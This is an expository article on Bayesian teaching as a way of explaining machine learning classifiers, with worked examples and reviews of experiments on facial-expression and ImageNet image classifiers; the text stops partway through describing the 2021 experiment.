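# Bayesian teaching as a method for explaining machine learning models

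## Explaining a model with examples chosen for a modelled learner

Bayesian teaching is a method for choosing examples to show to a learner. It uses a computable model of how that learner draws conclusions from evidence, and favours the examples that would lead the modelled learner to the conclusion the teacher wants to convey. Cognitive scientists devised it to describe how people teach each other. Since about 2016, Patrick Shafto and colleagues at Rutgers University–Newark have applied it to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of machine learning systems understandable to the people who use or check them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) introduced an unrelated use of the name, for a way of training language models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner.

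Much of the work on explanation concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of labels. A modern classifier learns from a large set of labelled cases and stores what it learns as many numerical weights, which mean little to people. Explanation by examples uses the training data instead of the weights. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" and not "dog", it might show two cats and two dogs from the training data beside the photograph. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that the approach works with any type of model and any type of data, and that it draws on people's ability to learn a principle from a few cases.

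The hard part is choosing which examples to show. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a lesson on even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, and someone drawing even numbers at random from a finite list, with replacement, would be equally likely to draw either set. Yet a newcomer who sees the first set will probably conclude that "even numbers" means the number 2. How useful a set is for teaching depends on what other ideas the newcomer might hold and how well the examples rule them out, so choosing good examples requires some model of the learner.

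In Bayesian teaching, the target model is the AI system whose behaviour needs explaining. The target inference is the fact about that system that the viewer should come to believe, such as the label it gave to one image. The learner model is a computable stand-in for the viewer, and the teaching set is the small group of examples the viewer sees.

### The teaching rule

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule for choosing a teaching set as

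$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x' \in \Omega} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here Θ is the target inference and x is a candidate teaching set. The learner model gives $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$, the probability that the modelled viewer assigns to the target inference after seeing x. Ω is the pool of candidates, which a designer can restrict, for instance to sets of at most four images to avoid overloading viewers. $P(x)$ is the weight each candidate has before its effect on the learner is considered, and it can favour sets that are smaller or easier to prepare. The denominator sums over the whole pool so that the probabilities add up to one. The result, $P_T(x \mid \Theta)$, is the teaching probability, which is the chance of choosing x as the explanation of Θ.

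Assumptions about the viewer enter through $P_L$, which Bayes' rule breaks into smaller parts:

$$P_L(\Theta \mid x) = \frac{P_L(x \mid \Theta)\,P_L(\Theta)}{\sum_{\Theta'} P_L(x \mid \Theta')\,P_L(\Theta')}$$

The prior $P_L(\Theta)$ is the viewer's belief in Θ before seeing any examples. The likelihood $P_L(x \mid \Theta)$ is how probable the viewer would find these examples if Θ were true. The denominator adds up the same product for every alternative Θ′ that the viewer might consider, which is why the rule penalises {2, 2, 2}. That set fits "even numbers", but it fits "the number 2" far better, so the alternative takes most of the probability. If a designer leaves out an alternative that real viewers have in mind, or misjudges the prior, the teaching probabilities will be correct only for a learner who differs from those viewers. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that the equation also covers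 other methods of explanation, and they warn that an inaccurate learner model will produce unreliable and confusing explanations.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a classifier receives a whole number from 1 to 10 and outputs "yes" if the number is at least some threshold t, and "no" otherwise. The target inference is the true threshold, t = 6. The viewer does not know t and begins with a uniform prior, which gives each of the ten values a probability of 1/10. The pool holds three teaching sets, each made of one "no" case and one "yes" case, and $P(x)$ is the same for all three.

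Suppose first that the viewer trusts the labels completely. A "no" at 5 rules out every threshold up to 5, and a "yes" at 6 rules out every threshold above 6, so this pair leaves only t = 6, with a posterior probability of 1. If the "yes" case is 8 instead, thresholds 6, 7 and 8 remain, each with probability 1/3. The pair (2 no, 9 yes) leaves seven thresholds, each with probability 1/7. The posteriors for t = 6 under the three pairs add up to about 1.48, and dividing each by that sum gives the teaching probabilities.

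Now suppose the viewer thinks each label is wrong 20% of the time. After (5 no, 6 yes), if the threshold is 6, both labels are correct, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under each of the nine other thresholds, exactly one label is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The posterior for 6 is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 9 × 0.16), or about 0.31. The table's values for the other pairs come from the same calculation.

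| Teaching set | Thresholds that fit both labels | Posterior for t = 6, labels trusted | Teaching probability | Posterior for t = 6, labels 20% unreliable | Teaching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 no, 6 yes | 6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 5 no, 8 yes | 6 to 8 | 1/3 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 2 no, 9 yes | 3 to 9 | 1/7 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The best pair is three times as good as the runner-up for the trusting viewer, but only about one and a half times as good for the doubting viewer. An explainer who wrongly assumes trust will still show the best pair most often, but will expect the viewer to be certain of the right answer when their belief in it has only risen from 0.10 to 0.31. The order of the pairs stays the same because the thresholds that fit the tighter pairs also fit the looser ones, which is rarely the case in real teaching problems.

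The weight $P(x)$ can also change the result. If a designer suspects that people have trouble with cases as close together as 5 and 6 and gives that pair half the weight of every other pair, the pair's teaching probability for the trusting viewer falls from 0.68 to about 0.51.

### Origins in research on human teaching

The idea behind the rule predates its use with machines. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed that data represent a hypothesis well when they give it a high posterior probability. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman turned a similar idea into a model of teaching, which they presented to the Cognitive Science Society in 2008. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths gave the full account in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014). They observed that most theories of learning assume examples arrive more or less at random, whereas a teacher picks them for a purpose.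 In their model the teacher chooses data d for a hypothesis h with probability proportional to $P_{learner}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among examples that are true of the concept, and as α grows the teacher becomes more likely to pick the best ones. In the threshold example, α = 2 would raise the best pair's teaching probability for the trusting viewer from 0.68 to 0.88. The paper fixed α at 1, which gives the teaching rule above when $P(x)$ is uniform.

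Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it so that a learner can guess the rectangle. The model predicts that the teacher should put two inside points in opposite corners and outside points close to the edge. Eighteen students played the teacher. Measured per unit of area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners and 97% of their outside points fell in the band nearest the rectangle. Students playing the learner behaved as if they knew this. Those who believed a teacher had picked the points tended to draw rectangles with the two inside points in the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

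That second result points to the part of the 2014 model that the explanation method leaves out. The learner in the game reasons about the teacher, who reasons about the learner, and so on. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, describe the calculation in a form that is easy to follow:

1. Draw up a table with a row for every possible set of examples and a column for every hypothesis, and put a 1 wherever the examples fit the hypothesis and a 0 elsewhere.
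2. Divide each column by its total. The columns now describe a teacher who picks at random among fitting examples.
3. Divide each row by its total. The rows now describe a learner who assumes such a random teacher.
4. Raise the entries to the power α and divide each column by its total again. The columns now describe a teacher who chooses examples with that learner in mind.
5. Continue with rows and columns in turn until the numbers stop changing.

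Bayesian teaching for explanation stops at the fourth step, though it may start from a different kind of learner model. The teacher takes the learner into account when choosing examples, but the learner does not reason about why the teacher chose them.

The threshold classifier shows what further steps would add. Suppose the pool now holds only single "yes" cases. A viewer who trusts the label and sees "6, yes" can rule out thresholds above 6 and gives each of the remaining six a probability of 1/6. A viewer who knows that a teacher following the rule chose the case can also infer that a threshold of 2 or 3 is less likely, because a lower number would have been a better choice for either. One more round of calculation raises this viewer's belief in t = 6 from 0.17 to about 0.30. If the teacher always picks the single best case, the viewer can conclude from "6, yes" that the threshold is 6,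 since the teacher would choose that case for no other threshold. Computer scientists who study teaching call such an understanding between teacher and learner collusion.

Collusion needs fewer examples but is fragile. An explainer who counts on it and shows "6, yes" alone leaves an ordinary viewer stuck at 1/6, while the pair (5 no, 6 yes) would have served both kinds of viewer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a general result in this direction. They studied people who teach robots by demonstration, and they compared a literal robot, which assumes that the person is simply doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that the person is trying to teach. In any game where both sides share the same payoff, the pairings rank as follows, from best to worst:

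- a teaching human with a pedagogic robot
- a teaching human with a literal robot
- a non-teaching human with a literal robot
- a non-teaching human with a pedagogic robot

The proof doesn't depend on which side is the machine, so it also applies to an AI explainer and a human viewer, provided the viewer makes the best possible use of what the explainer does. That is a strong assumption about people. If it holds, the explainer can plan for a literal viewer and do no worse when the viewer turns out to be more sophisticated.

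For their experiment, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*, which sixty online participants had given on a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty. The literal robot inferred the participants' objective slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when the participants were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan favour the explanation that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. Because the learner was a robot, the experiment bears on explanation to humans only by analogy.

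Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call their method a "one-step approximation" of the earlier model. One reason to stop after one step is the amount of computation, since even one step requires the learner's posterior for every candidate set. Another is that Yang, Folke and Shafto treat the human as a passive recipient of whatever the system selects.

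A fully recursive model does not necessarily match people well either. Ham and colleagues had 151 participants teach three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all of them. Another 295 participants then tried to recover the patterns from a single necklace. They identified more patterns from the fully recursive model's necklaces than from necklaces picked at random from those containing all three patterns, and more still from necklaces made by human teachers. The human teachers tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, as if they expected learners to read the beads like text. The standard model assumed no such reading order, and full recursion did not make up for that. Adding a left-to-right preference improved the model's predictions of the teachers' choices.

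### From human lessons to machine explanations

In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) used the teaching model, which had described human teachers, to convey what machines have learned. They applied it to a topic model, a program that sorts the words of a collection of documents into themes. Calculating the exact teaching probability requires a sum over every way of assigning words to topics, which is 59,049 terms for just ten words and three topics. They replaced the sum with an estimate from random samples and tested the method on synopses of a thousand films. To teach a topic that roughly corresponded to war, the method picked the synopsis of *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses with the highest probability under the topic model were dramas unrelated to war, so a high probability under the model is a poor guide to what will teach the model.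 In simulations with three topics and no human participants, one to three chosen documents taught a computer learner better than random ones did, but with four documents the advantage had largely disappeared.

A year later, Yang and Shafto proposed the method as a general tool for explainable AI. They reasoned that every machine learning model learns from data, which users can also understand, so training examples can serve as a common language between the two. The explanation is a small subset of the training data that would lead a learner to conclusions similar to those the model drew from all of it. The proposal covers any model with a Bayesian interpretation, which they argued includes most machine learning models, even deep networks. They could cite only one relevant experiment with people, by April Schweinhart, Eaves and Shafto in 2016, in which online participants who saw images picked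 by Bayesian teaching inferred a program's image categories more accurately than participants who saw, for example, the images with the highest likelihood.

Yang and Shafto acknowledged that work remained. The number of candidate sets grows very quickly; for example, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four images from a thousand. Their equation describes a single message, whereas explanation is usually a conversation. They wrote that the method most needed experiments with human users.

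They also distinguished it from machine teaching, a neighbouring line of research that looks for the single best teaching set. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, states the problem as finding the set D that minimises

$$-\log p(\theta^* \mid D) + \text{effort}(D)$$

where θ* is the truth to be taught and the effort term charges for each example or for examples that are hard to take in. The two approaches are close relatives. Minimising this quantity is the same as maximising $p(\theta^* \mid D)\,e^{-\text{effort}(D)}$, which is the top line of the teaching rule with $P(x)$ proportional to $e^{-\text{effort}(x)}$. They part ways over what to do with the result. In the threshold example with a trusting viewer and equal effort for every pair, machine teaching would show (5 no, 6 yes) every time. Bayesian teaching would show it about two times in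 three and spread the remainder over the other pairs.

Drawing example sets at random in proportion to their teaching probability sometimes means showing a worse pair. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that this can still do better on average when the learner model is somewhat wrong, because always choosing the set with the highest probability can repeat the same mistake every time. Random draws also produce explanations of varying predicted quality, which researchers need to test whether the predictions hold for people. In practice, users of Bayesian teaching often pick the set with the highest teaching probability, which avoids computing the denominator.

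A numerical case from Zhu shows how much the choice of examples can depend on the learner model. A learner has to discover that three outcomes occur 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, but starts with the opposite bias, expecting the first outcome most. With a fixed penalty for each example, the algorithm selects ten. A representative set of ten would contain the outcomes 1, 3 and 6 times, but the algorithm's set contains them 0, 2 and 8 times, overshooting to cancel the learner's bias. This set teaches a viewer with that bias well, but a viewer without it who took the examples as typical would conclude that the first outcome never happens.

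### How studies measure an explanation

Studies in this literature usually test an explanation by measuring fidelity, which is how often people's predictions of the target model's output match its actual output. In a two-choice task, the participant sees an image and two labels and picks the label they think the AI gave. Yang, Vong and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a barn that the classifier labelled "flagpole". Answering "barn" lowers fidelity, even though it correctly describes the picture, because it doesn't match the classifier's output.

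Learner models make predictions in the same task as people, so researchers can compare the two directly. Simulated fidelity is the probability that the learner model, given a teaching set, agrees with the target model. When the target inference is a label, simulated fidelity equals the term $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ in the teaching rule. If the learner model resembles real viewers, teaching sets with high simulated fidelity should produce high fidelity in people, and sets with low simulated fidelity should mislead them.

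Some studies overlay each image with a saliency map, which shows the parts that mattered to the classifier's decision. On the barn photograph, the map shows that the weathervane mattered more than the building, which hints that something may have gone wrong.

The participant who answers "barn" may be projecting their own beliefs, assuming that the AI will judge a case as they would. Online participants did this by default in experiments by Yang, Vong and colleagues. To detect belief projection, researchers measure fidelity separately on cases the AI gets right (sensitivity) and cases it gets wrong (specificity). A person who recognised every image correctly and always projected would score 100% on sensitivity and zero on specificity. An explanation could raise that person's fidelity only by revealing the AI's mistakes.

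## Teaching people what a classifier of facial expressions had learned (2018)

Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, used Bayesian teaching to show people what a classifier had learned about children's facial expressions. The classifier sorted photographs into six emotions. For each emotion, the target inference was the centre of the category, roughly the face the classifier would treat as its average member, and the teaching set was three photographs. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), a later paper from the same group, classes this as a global explanation, one that conveys what a model has learned in general, as opposed to a local explanation, which covers a single decision.

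### The classifier

The classifier used probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which Ioffe (2006) developed for tasks such as recognising people whose faces were not in the training data. PLDA represents each image as a point in space. The images in each category follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around a centre, and the centres follow a Gaussian distribution of their own. The distribution of centres serves as a prior for where a new category's centre is likely to lie, so PLDA can make a rough estimate of a category from one or two examples. This makes it a convenient model of a person learning from only three.

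In symbols, the model is

$$v_k \sim N(0, \Psi), \qquad u \sim N(v_k, I), \qquad d = m + Au$$

where $v_k$ is the centre of category k, u is the position of one example from that category, and d is the image as recorded. The average image m and the matrix A convert positions into images. The scatter of examples around their centre has variance 1 in every direction, and Ψ lists how widely the centres spread in each direction. A direction with a large value in Ψ separates the categories well, and a direction with a value of zero plays no part in classification. With six categories, Ioffe's fitting procedure leaves at most five directions with a value above zero, since six points never span more than five dimensions.

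Vong and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale, resized them to 400 × 400 pixels and compressed each one to 75 numbers, which kept just over 84% of the variation between images. They then fitted PLDA to these numbers. They chose PLDA because it had performed well on images and because the teaching rule applies directly to probabilistic models like it. Yang and colleagues later used PLDA on top of a neural network.

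### Why the ideal teacher exaggerates

The learner model is also a PLDA model, but one that doesn't yet know the category centres. Its belief about a centre v after n examples follows from Bayes' rule. In a single direction, with prior variance ψ, the logarithm of the prior is $-v^2/2\psi$ plus a constant, and each example $u_i$ adds $-(u_i - v)^2/2$. Collecting the terms that contain v gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(n + \tfrac{1}{\psi}\right)v^2 - 2n\bar{u}\,v\right]$$

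where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the examples. This is the logarithm of another Gaussian, so the posterior is

$$P_L(v \mid u_1, \ldots, u_n) = N\!\left(v \;\Big|\; \frac{n\psi}{n\psi + 1}\,\bar{u},\; \frac{\psi}{n\psi + 1}\right)$$

The learner's estimate is the average of the examples multiplied by a number below 1, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero, the position of the average face. This pull weakens as the number of examples grows.

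Suppose ψ = 1 and the viewer sees three examples. The viewer's estimate of the category's centre is then 0.75 times the examples' average, with a variance of 0.25. If the true centre is 1.5, examples that average 1.5 lead to an estimate of only 1.125. The best set averages 2.0, because 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.5. In general, the best average for n examples is the true centre multiplied by 1 + 1/(nψ), so the ideal teacher picks faces that are further from the average face than the category's typical members are. With thirty examples, the best average would fall to 1.55.

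The table compares this learner with a viewer who has no prior and accepts the average without adjusting it. Each value is relative to the best possible set for that viewer.

| Average of the three examples | Learner's estimate of the centre | Teaching probability for the modelled learner, relative to the best set | The same for a face-value viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
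| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Zhu had already derived the same overshoot for a learner who estimates the mean of a Gaussian. He also noticed that the spread of the examples doesn't affect this learner's estimate, because the learner treats the Gaussian's spread as known. Three copies of an image at 2 lead to the same estimate as images at 0, 2 and 4. Zhu called a set of identical examples "alarming" because it contradicts the learner's belief about the spread, but the learner never revises that belief. A person who saw three nearly identical faces, however, might well conclude that the category was narrow.

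There is some evidence that human teachers exaggerate too. Yang and Shafto describe a study of how adults talk to infants. The vowels in this speech cover a wider range than in ordinary speech, although some move closer together and some become more variable. The researchers modelled an infant who has to discover the vowel categories by grouping sounds, and found that the sounds Bayesian teaching selected for this learner were consistent with how adults speak to infants. Unlike the PLDA learner, the modelled infant also has to infer how much each category varies, so the spread of the examples matters.

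Whether exaggerated examples mislead a viewer who takes them at face value depends on where the other category lies. If two categories are centred at 1.5 and −1.5, their ideal sets average 2.0 and −2.0. The midpoint is still zero, so the viewer puts the boundary in the right place. If the centres are 1.5 and 0.5, the ideal sets average 2.0 and 0.67. The modelled learner corrects for the exaggeration and puts the boundary at 1.0, where the classifier has it, but the face-value viewer puts it at 1.33 and misjudges every image between 1.0 and 1.33.

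### What the learner was assumed to know

Vong and colleagues assumed that the learner had the same m, A and Ψ as the classifier and lacked only the centres. This is generous, because it means that the viewer describes a face with the same few combinations of pixel values as the classifier, and knows how far apart emotions tend to lie along each combination and how much faces with the same emotion differ. Real viewers are more likely to notice a mouth or a pair of eyebrows.

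The learner model also differs from real viewers in having no concept of anger or surprise and using the same prior for every category. It does not account for viewers wondering why someone chose these three faces, though the participants had reason to wonder because the instructions promised helpful examples.

### The experiment

The photographs came from the Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set (LoBue and Thrasher, 2015), a collection of 1,192 pictures of children aged 2 to 8 posing expressions. Vong and colleagues used the 484 that showed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise with an open mouth.

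The classifier had learned these emotions imperfectly. It labelled 84 faces fearful, although only 61 children had posed fear, so at least 23 of those labels were wrong. The researchers wanted to convey the classifier's version of each category, so they drew the teaching sets from all the faces it had put there, including any it had mislabelled. The number of possible sets of three ranged from 32,509 for sadness to 138,415 for disgust, few enough for a computer to score them all.

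The researchers recruited 105 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that a robot had learned to sort faces into categories and would provide helpful examples. On each trial, participants saw a target photograph beside two rows of three faces, marked Category A and Category B, and chose the category they thought the robot had assigned to the target. One row illustrated the emotion the child in the target photograph had posed, and the other illustrated one of the other five emotions, chosen at random. Nobody told the participants that the categories were emotions, and they received no feedback.

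Participants fell at random into one of three groups:

- The helpful group saw the sets with the highest teaching probability.
- The random group saw sets drawn at random from the same pools.
- The unhelpful group saw the sets with the lowest teaching probability.

Each participant completed 120 trials. The researchers dropped 32 of them because the classifier had assigned the target photograph to neither of the two displayed categories, so no answer could match its output. In the remaining 88 trials, the classifier had chosen the posed emotion 78 times and the other displayed emotion 10 times.

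### How much the choice of examples mattered

Fidelity was 72.5% in the helpful group, 69.3% in the random group and 66.6% in the unhelpful group. Guessing would have produced 50%. Over 88 trials, the average participant made about three more correct predictions with helpful sets than with random sets, and about five more than with unhelpful sets, the worst the method could find.

The trend across the three groups was significant (p = .013), but Vong and colleagues did not test helpful sets against random ones separately. The published trend test implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points among people within a group. By a rough calculation, with 36 people in each of the two groups, the gap of 3.2 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. So the study gives reasonable evidence that teaching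 probability separates good sets from bad ones, but only weak evidence that the best sets beat an arbitrary selection. The paper also reports leaving out 13 people who answered too quickly, yet the group sizes of 36, 36 and 33 still add up to all 105.

Fidelity varied far more with the emotion involved than with the type of teaching set. This fits one explanation Vong and colleagues offered for the small effect, that people already had firm ideas about facial expressions and three examples did little to change them. LoBue and Thrasher's data indicate how accurate those ideas are. They asked 100 students to choose the expression in each photograph from seven options. For the open-mouth faces that Vong and colleagues later used, accuracy ranged from 38% for fear to 74% for happiness, with sadness at 45%, and averaged about 65% across all 484. Vong and colleagues' participants chose between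 two rows, which should be easier than choosing among seven names.

Participants who projected their own reading of the faces onto the classifier would therefore have matched it on 78 of the 88 trials, as long as they read the faces correctly. Only the other ten trials required them to understand how the classifier differed from them. The paper does not report fidelity on those ten separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether examples can correct belief projection.

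Vong and colleagues also blamed the way they had chosen the sets. The method picked examples for each category separately, without regard to the target photograph or the opposite row. The examples were meant to show where a category's centre was, but people only had to decide which of two centres was nearer.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the one-dimensional learner has to classify an image at 1.5, and the true category centres are 1.5 and −1.5. The ideal sets, averaging 2.0 and −2.0, lead the learner to the exact centres, and it classifies the image correctly with probability 0.97. Sets averaging 4.0 and −4.0 lead it to centres at 3.0 and −3.0, so they have only about 1% of the best set's teaching probability. Yet with these sets the learner chooses correctly with probability above 0.99, because the two categories look further apart. Something similar may have happened in the experiment.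 Vong and colleagues noticed that many sets in the unhelpful group had led both the simulated learner and the participants to the right answer. They suggested choosing sets by the simulated learner's performance on each trial instead.

### What the correlation supports

For every trial in every group, Vong and colleagues also calculated simulated fidelity and compared it with human fidelity, the percentage of participants who chose the same category as the classifier. Over the 264 combinations of trial and group, the two correlated at r = 0.49, so simulated fidelity accounted for about 24% of the variation in human fidelity.

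The correlation shows that some of the same trials were easy or hard for both the learner model and people, but it is much less clear that the model captured how people learn from examples. A broad smile is easy to tell apart from an angry face almost regardless of which smiling and angry faces are shown as examples. If such trials were easy for both the model and the participants, the correlation would be positive even if the participants had ignored the differences between teaching sets. A stricter test would hold the trial constant and check whether the teaching set with the higher simulated fidelity also produced the higher human fidelity. Vong and colleagues report only the pooled correlation.

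The correlation also doesn't validate the rule that selected the examples. Vong and colleagues chose sets by teaching probability but correlated human performance with simulated fidelity, and the calculation above shows that these two measures can rank sets in opposite orders. The correlation is better evidence for their proposal to select examples by simulated fidelity than for the method they used.

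### An earlier test with photographs of scenes

The one earlier experiment with people that Yang and Shafto had cited used much harder test images. In *Automating the recoding, analysis, and interpretation pipeline using naturalistic visual scenes*, Schweinhart, Eaves and Shafto (2016) aimed to automate every step from raw images to a summary that an untrained person could use. They used a sampling technique from *Tractable Bayesian Teaching*, their chapter in the book *Big Data in Cognitive Science*. A program starts with one set of data points, makes a small random change, and compares the teaching probability before and after, so it doesn't have to score every candidate set. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. The denominator of the teaching rule cancels in that ratio,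 so the program never has to compute it.

The images were frames from a head-mounted camera that observers wore while walking through places such as a nature preserve, a house and a city centre. The researchers took 200 indoor and 200 outdoor scenes and reduced each to four numbers measuring the strength of horizontal, vertical and two diagonal orientations. A statistical model found two categories within each collection. Unlike the PLDA learner, this learner model had to infer the number of categories and the spread of each, as well as their centres.

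Participants saw one example image from each of two categories and then sorted 24 other images into those categories. The researchers chose ambiguous images for the sorting task. In the first experiment, with 357 people, some participants saw example pairs chosen by Bayesian teaching and others saw the images closest to the category averages. On indoor scenes, where the two categories overlapped heavily, participants who saw the Bayesian teaching pairs sorted more accurately (p < .001). On outdoor scenes, where the categories were well separated, the groups performed about equally (p = .90).

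That outdoor result leaves out one of the three teaching pairs, which the researchers set aside because people who saw it did much worse than those who saw the other two. Only 30% of the participants with this pair scored above chance. Had the researchers kept it, Bayesian teaching would have come out behind on outdoor scenes. One of the images in the pair showed a body of water, and to sort correctly, participants had to group open fields with it. Fields and water have similar orientations, so the four numbers the learner model used to describe each image barely differed between them, but most people saw two different kinds of place. The method therefore chose an example that worked only if viewers ignored the difference.

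A second experiment, with 285 people, used only indoor scenes and measured the orientations separately in nine regions of each image. It compared teaching pairs with the most typical pairs, meaning those with the highest likelihood under the model. Participants who saw teaching pairs were more accurate overall (p = .003). The categories were formed by either a topic model or a mixture model, which resembles PLDA in treating each category as a Gaussian distribution. The advantage of teaching pairs came mainly from the mixture model's categories. With the topic model's categories, teaching pairs did no better than typical ones, and people were less accurate in general. Schweinhart, Eaves and Shafto concluded that the whole process can be automated only with a psychologically appropriate model of the data.

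## Explaining an image classifier of everyday photographs to online participants (2021)

The earlier learner models described pictures by line orientations or compressed pixel values, neither of which is close to what people notice. In an experiment published in 2021, Yang and colleagues instead described pictures using ResNet-50, a neural network trained on photographs labelled by people. They argued that ResNet-50 was a good basis for a model of the viewer because its labels closely matched human ones. Each explanation now concerned the label the AI had given to one photograph, and 631 participants predicted these labels about 95,000 times in total.

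### Choosing four examples for each photograph

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories such as "barn", "flagpole" and "Yorkshire terrier". ResNet-50 converts a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns these into a label. That layer doesn't support the probabilistic learning from a few examples that the teaching rule requires, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with PLDA, the model that Vong and colleagues had used for faces. The combined system's first guess was right for 53% of photographs across the 1,000 categories. For the experiment, the researchers fitted the PLDA layer to about 100,000 training images from 100 of the categories and used this version as the target model.

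The learner model had the same features and the same PLDA parameters, but it knew the two categories on offer only from the teaching set, which held two images of each. It estimates each category's centre from its two images, with the same pull towards the average image as in the study of faces. It then compares how well the target photograph fits the two estimated categories:

$$f_L = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{AI}} + p_{\text{alt}}}$$

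Here $p_{\text{AI}}$ is how probable the target photograph is as a member of the category the AI chose, judging by the two examples of that category. The term $p_{\text{alt}}$ is the same quantity for the alternative category and its two examples. The result, $f_L$, is the simulated fidelity.

A one-dimensional case shows which examples score well. Suppose a photograph of a barn lies at 0.5, the AI has labelled it "flagpole", and ψ, the prior variance of the category centres, is 1. Given two examples from a category, the learner estimates its centre as two thirds of their average.

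| Average of the flagpole examples | Average of the barn examples | Learner's estimated centres | Simulated fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.5 and −2 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.68 |
| 3.75 | 0 | 2.5 and 0 | 0.20 |

The best set pairs flagpoles that resemble the target photograph with barns that look nothing like it. These examples may not be typical of flagpoles and barns, but they lead the learner to the AI's answer on this photograph. Vong and colleagues had essentially proposed this change after the study of faces.

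There are about 100 billion possible sets of four images for each pair of categories. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs from each category and combined them, which gave a million candidate sets per trial. They called a set helpful if its simulated fidelity was above 0.8.

The researchers chose the "random" sets so that simulated fidelity was spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the 150 trials, rather than drawing them by chance. On two fifths of the trials, simulated fidelity was below 0.4, so the examples favoured the label that the AI had not chosen. This spread helps test whether simulated fidelity predicts human performance, but it makes the random sets a weak stand-in for the four ordinary images a designer might pick.

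### Saliency maps as teaching with pixels

The teaching rule can also choose parts of an image. A mask hides some of the picture and leaves the rest visible, so a mask can play the role of a teaching set. For an image d with label y, the teaching probability of a mask m is

$$Q_T(m \mid y, d) \propto g_L(y \mid d, m)\,p(m)$$

where $g_L$ is the probability that the learner gives the image the label y when it sees only the visible part, and $p(m)$ is the weight the mask has beforehand. Yang and colleagues did not show people the single best mask. If a photograph contains seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one of them scores highly, but a viewer should learn that all seven count. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 smooth random masks and averaged them, weighting each by $g_L$. The average is the saliency map.

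Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had already arrived at nearly the same calculation in *RISE* (2018), without any theory of teaching. They wanted to explain a network without looking inside it, so they covered random parts of an image, recorded the network's score for a label each time, and averaged the masks, weighted by score. When ResNet-50 wrongly identified a cow in a photograph of sheep, their map showed that it had mistaken the black sheep for a cow. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets a pixel's value as the classifier's average score over all the masks that leave the pixel visible.

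A small case shows the equivalence. Suppose the barn photograph has just two parts, the weathervane and the building, and a mask is equally likely to show both, only the weathervane, only the building, or neither. The classifier gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.8 when it sees the weathervane alone, 0.6 when it sees both parts, and 0.1 in the other two cases. Under RISE, the weathervane's value is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7, and the building's is the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35. The teaching formula divides the sum of each part's two scores by the sum of all four scores, so the weathervane gets 1.4/1.6, or about 0.88, and the building gets 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44. Under both methods, the weathervane counts twice as much as the building. More generally, the two maps differ only by a constant factor if every pixel has the same chance of being visible. Yang and colleagues also generated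 their masks with smooth random functions instead of enlarged coarse grids.

The equivalence means that the theory covers a popular technique, but this use of the theory assumes little about people, because the learner given the masked image is ResNet-50 itself. Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately kept people out of their main evaluation because they wanted maps that reflected the network accurately, whether or not they made sense to people. Calling the network a learner does not change the map it produces. Yang, Folke and Shafto later modelled how people read such maps in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*.

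The maps also explained a slightly different model from the one whose labels participants had to predict. They came from the original ResNet-50, which chooses among 1,000 labels, rather than the version with a PLDA layer. The map for a target photograph therefore showed which parts would lead the original network to the label that the PLDA version had given.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 25 who answered too quickly. Participants read that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. They completed 150 trials of the two-choice task without feedback.

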